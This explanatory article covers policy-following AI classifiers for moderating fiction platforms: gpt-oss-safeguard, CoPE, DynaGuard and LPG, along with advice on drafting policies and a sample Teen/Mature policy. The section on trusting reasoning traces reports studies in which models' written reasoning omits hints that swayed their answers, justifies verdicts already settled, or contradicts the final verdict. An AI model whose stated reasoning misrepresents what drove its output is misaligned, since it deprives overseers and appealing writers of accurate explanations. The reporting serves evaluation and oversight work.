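A platform can't treat the "confidence" field like Llama Guard's score, which is a probability, because the word "high" is part of the text the model generated. A developer could use the probability of the verdict token instead, but after a page of reasoning, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) measured the effect on smaller classifiers. When each threshold was set so that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a classifier that did not reason caught 44.8% of the harmful texts, and one that reasoned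 caught 10.1%. A platform that relies on fine adjustments to a threshold would lose much of that control with a reasoning classifier.

In return, the platform can define its own labels, such as AI Dungeon's four ratings. OpenAI's sample policy on spam uses a graded scale, from harmless messages up to fraud that a human should see. The policy also gives every text two labels, one for the spam it contains and another for any request to produce spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam but contains none. An AI story service could use the same pair of labels for a player's move, because "describe the torture in detail" asks for a scene without depicting one.

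### Sizes, hardware and the 2026 update

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. Both use only part of their weights for each token, which makes them faster than their total size suggests.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Weights used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor | A graphics processor with 16 GB of memory |

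TechInformed, a trade publication, quotes the memory figure for the smaller model from its model card. Some desktop computers have that much memory, so a volunteer-run archive could try the model without renting a server. OpenAI recommends the smaller model where a quick response matters.

OpenAI releases both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, with an added usage policy. The licence allows anyone to use and change the models and to sell products built on them, so a platform could fine-tune gpt-oss-safeguard on its own moderators' decisions.

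Unlike Llama Guard 4, the models accept only text, so a platform needs another tool for book covers and character portraits.

In March, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced the year's main addition, a set of ready-made policy prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. They were written with advice from everyone.ai and Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families. Three of the six subjects they cover directly concern fiction: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, and romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. An adult story service would have to adapt them because it probably hosts a lot of romantic roleplay on purpose.

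OpenAI's listed releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026 included several GPT-6 models and an image generator but no new safeguard model, so the two safeguard models from October 2025 appear to be current.

### How far to trust the reasoning trace

For a moderator, the trace is the most attractive part of the system because it could help tell a writer why a chapter was removed. A category code explains this poorly. ROOST, an open-source safety organisation, worked with OpenAI on the release. Its launch announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a model that can explain its moderation decisions. The model can do this only if the trace reflects what produced the verdict.

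During training, OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise the model for how its reasoning trace read, which should make the trace more trustworthy. If it had rewarded sensible-looking reasoning, the model might have learned to produce it regardless of what determined the verdict.

However, nothing ensures that the trace is tidy or accurate. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. In the captain's scene, a trace might cite a nonexistent rule T3 or wrongly describe T1 as a ban on any depiction of torture. A moderator can catch such mistakes by checking the trace against the policy. Because of these errors, OpenAI intends raw traces for developers and safety staff, not the general public. If a platform pasted one into a removal notice, it might tell a writer that she had broken a rule that is not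 in its policy.

Reading the trace cannot show whether the reasoning affected the verdict, so researchers have tested this by experiment. Na trained two copies of a small language model with 1.24 billion weights on 127,465 moderation examples, each with a verdict and a written justification. One copy was trained to write the justification and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

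Na then had a reasoning classifier write new traces for the same inputs and took a majority vote of the verdicts. This changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. He also trained a probe, a small program that estimates the coming verdict from the classifier's internal state. The probe's average probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 both early in the trace and at the end. Na concludes that the classifier had largely settled on its verdict before it wrote the reasoning, which served as a justification.

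*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that two independent reasoning traces for the same text led to different verdicts in 2.5% of cases, and that longer traces were no more likely to end in a correct verdict.

Stable verdicts are weak evidence that reasoning has no effect, because correct reasoning would also produce the same verdict each time. Na's probe and his comparison of the two copies are stronger evidence. But his classifiers sorted texts into fixed kinds of harm, where a first impression is often enough, and he expects reasoning to be more useful for policies with several steps or with rules that combine. The *SafePyramid* results also suggest this. On a fiction platform, the trace for a plain ban on advertising may therefore be little more than a justification, while the trace for a rule with an exception is more likely to have contributed to the verdict.

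Even at a 2.5% rate of disagreement, a platform that ran 10,000 chapters through such a classifier twice would get a different verdict on about 250 of them, more than the 100 that broke a rule in the earlier example. A writer who appealed might win or lose because of a random choice of words in the trace. The platform could make the verdicts repeatable by always taking the most probable token, though they could still be wrong.

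A trace can also leave out something that affected the verdict. Young (2026) tested this in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b, on which the larger safeguard model is based. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another AI model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

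For gpt-oss-120b, 84.9% of the traces acknowledged the hint, the second-highest rate of the 12 models. The lowest was 39.7%. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, only 16.7% of gpt-oss-120b's traces acknowledged it. A fiction platform could create much the same situation by accident if its software sent the classifier a chapter with a note that the previous check had passed it. The note might sway the verdict without appearing in the trace. Young did not test moderation, and further training may have changed how the safeguard models behave here, but leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt would do no harm.

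Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in 93.0% of gpt-oss-120b's traces and in none of its final answers. He sees this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer and gave it little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, the rationale in a JSON output does not summarize everything in the trace, so a platform that expects appeals should store both.

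Finally, the verdict may contradict the trace. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers that reason about harm under written safety rules. Some traces described a harmful risk but ended in the label "safe", and others described a text as acceptable but ended in "unsafe". Both errors appeared in a model the researchers had trained on examples of reasoning followed by a verdict. They scored each case on whether the trace applied the rules correctly and whether the verdict followed from the trace. The classifier was less accurate on low-scoring cases.

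This kind of failure is the easiest for a platform to act on. If the trace for the captain's scene ends with the conclusion that T1 does not apply but the output is 1, a second program can detect the mismatch and send the scene to a moderator before anyone removes it.

If a trace matches its verdict but a moderator still doubts it, the moderator can edit the scene and run it again. The invented trace above relied on Mara's distress. If the moderator deletes the sentence about her and the verdict stays at 0, her distress was not needed for that verdict. If the verdict changes to 1 on several runs, the moderator has better evidence for the explanation than the trace alone.

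## Training a classifier to follow the written rule instead of its own habits

A classifier may flag gore even when a horror site gives it a policy that allows gore. Language models learn during training what people tend to regard as harmful, and developers usually reinforce this with safety training. If what they learned outweighs the policy in the prompt, the horror site will get much the same verdicts as a children's site.

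Dave Willner used to run trust and safety at OpenAI and co-founded Zentropi, which makes the classifier CoPE. Willner (2026) wrote in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that even frontier models tend to classify in line with their own safety training. He has a competing product to promote, but other researchers found a similar problem in a test on images.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images under different policies, with nearly every image permitted by some and forbidden by others. A policy for medical education might allow a nude photograph that a policy for families forbids. The pair score counts how often a model judged the same image correctly under both a permitting and a forbidding policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it is right half the time but has a pair score of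 zero. Llama Guard 4 came close to this, with an accuracy of 51.4% and a pair score of 1.6%. The best general-purpose model tested, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a pair score of 50.6%.

F1 can hide the failure. If half the cases in a test are violations, a classifier that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. One classifier in the image test had an F1 of 59.2% but judged only 3.2% of the pairs correctly.

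### Opposite labels for the same text

Chakrabarti, Willner and their co-authors trained CoPE with a method they call Contradictory Example Training, designed so that the model does poorly in training if it ignores the policy. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appears many times with different policies and sometimes with opposite labels.

The invented sentence "The knight's arm lay in the snow, still holding its sword" is labeled 1, for a violation, under a policy that forbids any description of an injury. It is labeled 0 under a policy that forbids only threats against real people. The sentence is identical in both examples, so the model can get both right only by using the policy.

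If q is the share of policies that forbid a given text, a model that ignores the policy does best by always giving the more common label. Its accuracy on that text is then:

best accuracy without the policy = max(q, 1 − q)

If three of five policies forbid the sentence about the knight, a model can score 60% by ignoring the policies and always answering that the sentence is forbidden. If all five forbid a text, the model can score 100% this way, so it learns nothing from that text about following a policy. The method therefore needs many borderline texts. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose subjects for which they could find texts ranging from mild to extreme.

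They covered seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which they defined as incivility towards other people in a conversation. For each subject, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. For some subjects, they also made three to five further versions of each policy by deleting a definition or a subcategory and leaving the rest unchanged. Each of these subjects had about 15 to 25 policies, and each policy had its own labels for the same texts. AI Dungeon's ratings, from Everyone to Mature, form a similar range of strictness.

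Most of the labels came from SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4. People settled the cases where two wordings of the same policy produced different labels, a procedure that Chakrabarti and colleagues call Binocular Labeling.

The method also needs policies that give a clear answer, because a vague rule lets the model fall back on general ideas about what is offensive. CoPE's training therefore left out rules that require a reader to infer an author's intentions. This excludes many rules that fiction platforms use, such as KDP's ban on books that glorify rape. Episode's ban on scenes that portray self-harm "as feeling good" is closer to what CoPE learned to apply.

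### How well CoPE did

CoPE is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion weights. It answers with a single token, 0 or 1, and gives no explanation. Each answer takes less than 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, which may still exceed the 100-millisecond limit that CoPE's makers set for real-time filtering.

To test it, Chakrabarti and colleagues held back some texts and some policy variants from training. They gave each model a policy and a text where possible, and tested the fixed classifiers only on policies that matched their categories. The results for sexual content, the subject closest to the needs of many fiction platforms, were:

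| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 96% | 83% | 89% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion weights | 96% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 48% | 95% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 100% | 43% | 60% |

A model's habits can be too lenient for a policy as well as too strict. Llama Guard 3 flagged no permitted texts but missed more than half of the violations. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 was too strict, and more than half of its flags were wrong. An erotica site would have more trouble with the wrong flags, and a site for children with the missed violations.

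CoPE's F1 was 91% for hate speech, 90% for toxicity and 88% for self-harm. GPT-4o scored 87%, 75% and 88% on the same tests. CoPE's weakest result was an F1 of 73% for harassment, with a precision of 69%. GPT-4o's F1 for harassment was 30% because it caught only 17% of the violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether harassment is especially hard to judge or their data were inconsistent. They published no figures for violent threats or drug sales, and they tested only in English.

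CoPE's makers ran these tests themselves, mostly on their own test sets. They had labelled much of that material the same way as the training data, which probably gave CoPE an advantage. CoPE's lead almost disappeared on the one clearly external test, Ethos, a public set of hate speech examples compiled by other researchers. CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%, Llama Guard 3 scored 83% and ShieldGemma 82%.

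The results also don't show how much of CoPE's accuracy came from the contradictory labels. Measuring that would require a second copy of the model, trained on the same texts but without contradictions. The figures don't show how often CoPE changed its verdict on a text when only the policy changed, either, because each figure combines the results for a whole subject.

Song and colleagues came nearer to isolating the effect in their work on images. They trained a model on pairs in which one policy permitted an image and another forbade it, and added a penalty based on the difference between its two scores:

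penalty = max(0, m − [s(forbidden | forbidding policy) − s(forbidden | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the verdict "forbidden", and m is the gap the developers want between the two scores. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score twice and gets the full penalty m. The penalty is zero once the forbidding policy raises the score by at least m.

With this penalty, the larger of the two models reached a pair score of 72.1% and an average F1 of 76.9%. Training it on the contradictory pairs without the penalty lowered its F1 from 72.9% to 59.2%. CoPE was also trained without such a penalty, but on far more variants of each policy, so this result may not apply to it.

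### DynaGuard and its 40,000 policies

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) relies on a large variety of policies instead. The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and then combined and reworded these into 40,000 policies. Most of the rules are for business chatbots, such as "Do not give discounts", but a few would suit a story service, such as "Avoid references to warfare".

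For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation in which a chatbot followed or broke its rules. GPT-4o then checked the conversation against one rule at a time, and the conversation counted as a violation if the chatbot broke any rule. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 harder cases. The final training mixture also included 40,000 examples from older safety datasets.

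DynaGuard can reason before its verdict or answer directly. In training, a third of the examples had a reasoning trace before the label and the rest had only the label. An operator chooses the mode by starting the model's output with a thinking or answering marker, and can also request a short explanation after a direct verdict. A platform could use direct answers for most chapters and save the reasoning for appeals.

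On DynaBench, the team's handmade test of 543 conversations, reasoning made almost no difference to DynaGuard's eight-billion-parameter version, which had an F1 of 73.1% with reasoning and 72.5% without. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, even though Hoover and colleagues had added the policy to its prompt as an extra category.

They also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on their business policies. One copy learned from labels alone, while the other also learned from reasoning traces and then went through reinforcement learning. On DynaBench, the labels-only copy had an F1 score of 75.9% and the other 75.4%. On WildGuard's test of harmful content, a subject this training had not covered, the labels-only copy scored 53.2% and the other 68.0%. Reasoning may have helped with the unfamiliar subject, but reinforcement learning could also explain some of the gain.

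DynaGuard had much more trouble with complicated rules. Its eight-billion-parameter version misjudged 60.7% of the cases chosen to test rules with several clauses. Wattpad's rule for characters under 18, with its exception for allusions, is one such rule.

### Deleting and reordering the rules

A high score on a policy test does not prove that the model used the policy. A conversation in which a customer coaxes a chatbot into giving in may look like a violation whatever the rules are. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports two experiments that check for this problem.

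In one experiment, the researchers took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and ran the classifiers again. The texts broke none of the remaining rules, so the correct verdict was now "safe". In the other experiment, they kept every rule but listed the rules in the original order, in reverse and in a random order, which should not affect the verdict.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with reasoning | DynaGuard-8B |
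|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with the full policy | 26.9% | 55.1% | 56.6% |
| Verdicts that correctly became "safe" after the deletion | 64% | 82% | 36% |
| Accuracy with the rules in their original order | 75.60% | 77.25% | 81.65% |
| Average accuracy across the three orders | 72.83% | 77.68% | 74.23% |

The accuracy figures come from a different test set than the F1 scores.

DynaGuard's 36% accuracy in this experiment is a serious weakness for a platform that changes its rules. If the platform deleted its ban on gore and resubmitted 100 chapters that the ban had covered, DynaGuard would, at that rate, give the correct new verdict on only 36 of them.

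The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning is harder to interpret. Its low F1 suggests that it passed many violations even with the full policy, and a model that passes nearly everything will often be right when the rule is removed. Comparing DynaGuard with Qwen3-4B with reasoning is fairer because their F1 scores were similar, and there the general-purpose model scored 46 points higher.

Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's special training eroded its ability to reason about a policy. They may be right, but they did not test the Qwen3 model that Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard from, so their experiment cannot show what DynaGuard lost in training. The training data suggest a likely cause. Hoover and colleagues wrote each conversation to fit a particular policy, so the model could learn to recognise conversations that sounded like violations. CoPE's training discouraged this by pairing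 the same text with many policies, although nobody has published a deletion test of CoPE.

Changing the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points and that of Qwen3-4B without reasoning by 2.8 points. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy did not fall, and it gave the same verdict in different orders 89.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% without reasoning. But reasoning does not always make a classifier consistent. GuardReasoner-3B, which was trained to reason mainly about standard kinds of harm, was the least consistent of the four models at 65.7%, and its accuracy rose by 6.4 points when the rules were out of order.

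Later developers have built both experiments into their training. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for AI agents by pairing the same records of an agent's actions with policies that had different permissions and exceptions. They also reordered and renumbered the rules.

Li and colleagues built a classifier, LPG, to get the benefit of reasoning without the delay. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. LPG instead feeds the internal state back in directly, for four steps to analyse the user's intent and six to compare the text with the rules. It then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". The researchers trained LPG's internal states to resemble those of a model that wrote out its reasoning in full. On a version of DynaBench with reordered and deleted rules, LPG was right 72.2% of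 the time, compared with 68.1% without those steps. Written reasoning reached 73.1% but took almost five times as long as LPG. A moderator can see which rule LPG applied but not how it reached the verdict.

### Is reasoning necessary?

A classifier can follow a written policy without reasoning, at least when the rules are clear. CoPE did so on its makers' tests, and so did the image model that Song and colleagues trained. A version they trained to reason first did worse. After the first stage of training, the larger model's pair score was about 51% with reasoning and 70% without.

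Reasoning appears more useful to models without such specialised training. It improved Qwen3-4B's result in the deletion experiment, and on the image pairs it raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 4.4% to 17.8%. It also increased the average time per image from 0.09 seconds to about 20 seconds.

These results fit Na's finding that reasoning added nothing on fixed kinds of harm. Na suggests that the usual tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and the deletion experiment supports this. A classifier can score well on an ordinary test by recognising harmful text, but after a rule is deleted it also has to recognise what the policy no longer forbids. Whether training forced a classifier to use the policy therefore matters more to a fiction platform than whether the classifier writes a reasoning trace. A trace may still help with exceptions, where DynaGuard made many of its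 errors.

Li and colleagues did not include gpt-oss-safeguard in either experiment. Like Qwen3-4B with reasoning, it writes a trace before the verdict, but OpenAI trained it specifically to apply policies, so it could perform better or worse.

The closest published evidence is *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small classifier that answers one yes-or-no question about a text, without reasoning. The test included harmful texts that fell outside the question. For example, if the question was about deliberate physical harm and the text described a kidnapping, the correct answer was "no". The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, at high reasoning effort, had the best F1 at 94.1%. Shieldstral scored 91.3% with a single token of output.

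This is good evidence that gpt-oss-safeguard does not simply flag anything harmful. However, telling a kidnapping from an assault is easier than applying a policy that allows a graphic assault in one story and forbids it in another. A platform could test this by taking chapters that gpt-oss-safeguard has correctly flagged, deleting the rule they broke from the policy and running them again. Starting with flagged chapters would avoid the uncertainty in Qwen3-4B's 64%.

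## Writing a fiction policy that the classifier can apply

A classifier trained to follow written rules still needs rules it can apply, and Willner argues that drafting them is now the slowest step in automated moderation. Few fiction platforms could give it their public rule pages unchanged. AI Dungeon, for example, leaves "gray areas" to its moderators' discretion.

### The advice from OpenAI and ROOST

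OpenAI and ROOST recommend dividing a policy into four parts. The instruction covers what the model should do and how it should answer, and the definitions explain the key terms. The criteria describe what breaks the policy and what does not. The examples are four to six short borderline cases, some that break the policy and some that do not. The policy should read like a handbook for moderators, with headings and clear categories, rather than like an essay.

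Definitions matter because a model fills gaps with its own assumptions. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, report that when a hate speech policy did not list the groups it protected, the model often either overlooked some of them, such as groups defined by gender, or protected groups nobody had in mind, such as hobbyists.

OpenAI and ROOST also warn against words such as "generally" and "usually", which they associate with false positives and confusion. A rule that stories "generally may not describe wounds" implies that some stories may, but doesn't specify which. If a question is truly open, the policy should send the text to a person, which OpenAI and ROOST find especially helpful for differences between regions and languages. A policy should also state which rule wins when two conflict, and which violation to report when a text breaks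 several rules. OpenAI and ROOST suggest giving the answer format near the top and again just before the examples.

OpenAI reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best in early testing, though the model can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Policies that are too short lack detail, and overly long ones may confuse the model. A platform with several subjects can condense each policy to 300 to 600 tokens and put them all in one prompt, but OpenAI found that each added policy causes a "small but meaningful" loss of accuracy. OpenAI gives no figures, so a platform would have to measure the loss itself by adding and removing policies.

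An experiment at Spotify suggests that a longer policy helps a classifier when the added text contains new information. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of a policy and had it sort requests for music playlists into categories such as hate and self-harm. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version of the same content. Average accuracy rose when they added new facts and examples. For a fiction platform, a definition of a wound is probably worth including, while a preamble about the community's values probably isn't. GPT-4o-mini is an older model that does not reason before it answers, so gpt-oss-safeguard may be less sensitive to wordiness.

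Two of the versions had almost the same accuracy, 78.9% and 79.0%, but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Rewording a policy could therefore change the decisions individual writers get without changing the platform's average results.

The order of the rules is less settled. Willner and Chakrabarti advise putting permitted content first, because most texts are permitted and a model tends to stop at the first category that fits. OpenAI's template lists violations first, but its sample policy on spam begins with what is allowed. Order can change verdicts, as it did for DynaGuard, and the position of exceptions seems to matter most. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked four models to judge records of AI agents' actions, then reworded the policy in ways that human annotators had certified as equivalent. The rewording changed up to 9.1%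 of verdicts, beyond the models' ordinary variation between runs. For three of the four models, moving exceptions out of their rules and into a section at the front was the most disruptive change. A platform whose fiction policy has many exceptions should therefore keep the policy in the order it tested.

### A policy for Teen and Mature stories

The policy below is for an invented platform with two ratings. The platform's software puts the story's rating in the system message with the rules, so writers do not control the rating line.

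```
# STORY POLICY
Rating of this story: Teen

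## INSTRUCTIONS
Judge the passage by the rules for the rating above. Reply ALLOWED,
VIOLATES or REVIEW. After VIOLATES or REVIEW, add the rule number.

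## DEFINITIONS
- Wound detail: words that tell how an injury looks, sounds or feels.
  A statement that someone was hurt or killed is not wound detail.
- Hateful speech: words that call people less than human, or call for
  harm to them, because of race, religion, nationality, disability,
  sex, gender identity or sexual orientation.
- Character: anyone in the story, including a narrator who takes part.
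- Method detail: words that tell what a person used to harm themself,
  or how they did it.

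## RULES
- V1. Wound detail VIOLATES at Teen and is ALLOWED at Mature.
- H1. Hateful speech by a character is ALLOWED at both ratings.
- H2. Hateful speech by the author, or by a narrator who is not a
  character, VIOLATES at both ratings.
- S1. Method detail VIOLATES at both ratings.
- S2. Self-harm or recovery without method detail is ALLOWED at both
  ratings.

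## PRECEDENCE AND REVIEW
- VIOLATES overrides REVIEW, and REVIEW overrides ALLOWED.
- If a passage breaks several rules, name the first of S1, H2, V1.
- If the passage does not show who speaks hateful words, reply
  REVIEW H2.

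## EXAMPLES
Reply ALLOWED, VIOLATES or REVIEW, with a rule number if needed.
- "The guard fell and did not get up." ALLOWED
- "The cut on his arm gaped." Teen: VIOLATES V1. Mature: ALLOWED
- "'People of that faith are animals,' said the mayor." ALLOWED
- "Author's note: People of that faith are animals." VIOLATES H2
- "He had not hurt himself since spring." ALLOWED
```

The policy is roughly 450 tokens long, which is within OpenAI's suggested range. The third and fourth examples contain the same insult, so only the speaker can account for the different labels. The list has no example of an S1 violation because such an example would have to describe a method. A platform might add one to its private copy.

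The table applies the policy to four invented passages. The author derived the labels by hand from the rules, and no model produced them.

| Passage | Teen | Mature |
|---|---|---|
| Agnes stirred the powder into the Colonel's sherry at nine. By ten he was dead in his chair and she had washed the glass. | ALLOWED | ALLOWED |
| "Foreigners are vermin," the Duke told the crowd. "Drive them into the sea." The crowd cheered. | ALLOWED | ALLOWED |
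| Noor had not hurt herself for two years. On Tuesdays she still went to the group, and on Fridays her brother cooked. | ALLOWED | ALLOWED |
| The arrow struck Pell below the collarbone with a sound like a boot leaving mud. He sat down in the snow and looked surprised. | VIOLATES V1 | ALLOWED |

The murder passes because it contains no wound detail. It does reveal how Agnes killed the Colonel, but S1 covers only methods of self-harm. H1 allows the Duke's speech because he is a character. If the software had split the chapter so that the classifier received only his words, without his name or the quotation marks, the label would be REVIEW H2.

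Noor's passage shows why the policy needs an order of precedence. If the writer named what Noor once used to hurt herself, S2 would still cover the recovery, but S1 would forbid the detail. VIOLATES overrides ALLOWED, so the passage would break the policy at both ratings.

Most readers would call Pell's injury mild. The passage breaks V1 only because the policy's definition of wound detail includes how an injury sounds. A classifier that relied on the ordinary meaning of "graphic" would probably let it through, which would be an error under this policy. The platform's staff might decide they never meant to keep such a sentence out of Teen stories and narrow the definition to how an injury looks, before any writer had a chapter removed because of it. OpenAI suggests using gpt-oss-safeguard for this kind of test, to find definitions that are too broad and examples that are unclear.

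### One rule with two readings

Suppose an earlier draft of the policy had a single rule on hateful speech: "A villain may use hateful speech if the story does not endorse it." The Duke's speech would show the problem with this rule.

On one reading, a story endorses a character's words only if it tells or shows the reader that they are true. Nothing in the passage does that, so the speech is allowed. On the other reading, a story endorses a villain's speech unless something in the story challenges it. The crowd cheers and nobody objects, so the speech breaks the rule. Both are reasonable readings of "endorse", so a classifier could reach either verdict without making a mistake.

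H1 and H2 replace the test of endorsement with a test of who is speaking, which a reader can usually tell from the page. They also avoid the word "villain", since it is not always clear early in a story who the villain is. However, the classifier would allow every passage of a novel in which every foreigner turns out to be a traitor and the Duke saves the country, as long as only characters voiced the hatred.

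Disputes like this one are common when models apply broad rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the written principles Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. They asked five other models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" was among the worst, with the models split more than 85% of the time.

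He and colleagues also looked at cases where narrow and broad readings of a rule led to opposite verdicts. Without instructions on how to read the rules, all five models tended towards the broad reading, though this varied by rule. If gpt-oss-safeguard does the same, a platform that permits dark fiction should worry more about prohibitions that cover too much than about ones that cover too little.

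When He and colleagues told all five models to use the same reading strategy, such as following the literal text, the models usually disagreed less. The effect depended on the rule, though, and only a few strategies helped with the one about humanity's benefit. A fiction platform could add such an instruction to its policy, for example "Apply each rule only to what its words cover." But replacing a word like "endorse" is more dependable than telling the model to read it narrowly.

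### Finding ambiguity with two wordings

The person who drafted a rule often has trouble seeing its second reading. Binocular Labeling, the method that Chakrabarti and colleagues used to prepare CoPE's training policies, looks for these second readings by applying two wordings of the same policy to the same texts. It has five steps:

1. A person drafts the policy. A language model rewrites it, changing as much of the language as possible while keeping the meaning, and a person tidies the result.
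2. An AI labelling tool labels a set of texts under the paraphrase, then labels them again under the original.
3. People set aside every text that received the same label twice and read the rest. For each, they keep the label that follows the original policy more faithfully.
4. They revise the original to remove whatever caused the disagreements, with help from the tool's explanations.
5. They repeat the process with a new paraphrase until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

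F1 normally compares a classifier's flags with correct answers. Here it compares two sets of flags with each other:

F1 = 2 × texts flagged under both wordings / (flags under the original + flags under the paraphrase)

Suppose a platform labels 1,000 passages. The classifier flags 100 under the original wording and 96 under the paraphrase, including 88 flagged under both. F1 is 176 / 196, or about 0.898, just short of the 0.90 threshold. The results differ on 20 passages, 12 flagged only under the original and 8 only under the paraphrase, so the staff have 20 passages to read instead of 1,000.

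The method might reveal a problem with the word "race" in the policy above. In a fantasy novel, elves and orcs are races, so if the narrator remarks that orcs are beasts, the classifier may find a violation of H2. If the policy is paraphrased with "ethnic background" instead of "race", the classifier might allow the same remark. A person who read both verdicts would see that the policy does not mention invented peoples and could add a line about them.

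A policy can score high and still be unclear, partly because agreement on easy texts can hide disagreement on hard ones. Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that accuracy is a misleading measure of moderation because it doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones, and the same is true of agreement. Suppose the 1,000 passages include 100 plain violations, which both wordings catch, and 10 borderline speeches like the Duke's, each flagged under only one wording. F1 is 200 / 210, or about 0.95, so the policy passes the test even though the wordings disagree about every borderline speech. A platform should therefore calculate agreement on borderline passages separately.

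The method also misses any error that the labelling tool makes under both wordings. If the tool counts heavy drinking as "self-harm" both times, the labels match and nobody reads the passage at this stage. To find such errors, somebody has to label a sample by hand without seeing the tool's labels.

In other cases, different wordings of a policy produce different verdicts even though the policy is clear. Of the changed verdicts that Weng and colleagues observed, 18% to 43%, depending on the model, were on clear cases under policies with the same meaning. Those changes came from the models, so rewriting the policy might not have prevented them. A platform can estimate this effect by labelling its passages twice under identical wording. If the repeat produces 15 disagreements and a paraphrase produces 20, most of the 20 are probably weak evidence about the policy.

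Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a policy as clear when human readers reach 0.9 agreement on it, but the procedure stops when two sets of machine-made labels reach 0.9. It therefore doesn't measure whether a platform's moderators would agree, and the platform has to ask them to find out.

### Ready-made policies for teenagers

A platform can also start from a policy that somebody else has tested. The six policies that OpenAI published in March 2026 cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, roleplay, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, and age-restricted goods. They do not include all of OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI notes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filtering too broad.

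OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, which offers prompts for developers to download, includes a roleplay policy titled "Dangerous or inappropriate roleplay". Each policy comes with test cases, and OpenAI advises running them before deploying any change to the prompt. A story platform that wants to loosen the policy for adults can use these tests to check whether its edit changed any results other than the intended ones.

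Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, offers tests that have the same names as four of OpenAI's policies but use Promptfoo's own criteria. Its roleplay test, described in *Teen Safety Plugins*, shows how precise a roleplay rule can be. The test allows a chatbot talking with a teenager to write non-immersive third-person fiction, and to voice a villain's threats as long as there is no physical contact. It does not allow the chatbot to act out physical violence in the first or second person, or romantic intimacy with a minor.

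A classifier can easily recognise grammatical person, but the test uses it as a stand-in for how deeply the teenager is involved in the scene. "You swing the axe at the troll" would fail, while "Brynn swings the axe at the troll" could pass, even if the teenager is playing Brynn. A text adventure that addresses its players as "you" would fail the test in almost any fight.

None of OpenAI's six titles mentions suicide or self-harm. Vys' *Part 1*, an account by a child-safety group of its work with CoPE's maker Zentropi, describes a policy on that subject. The policy has one version for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17. In place of a simple yes or no, each version has four outcomes:

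- remove the content
- keep it, but with a warning and out of search and recommendations
- keep it without a warning, but still out of search and recommendations
- allow it normally

For the older group, Vys decided how to treat each kind of content separately instead of relaxing every rule by one step. It moved active thoughts of suicide from removal to the second outcome, and passive thoughts from the second to the third. Education that follows safe-messaging advice was allowed normally in both versions.

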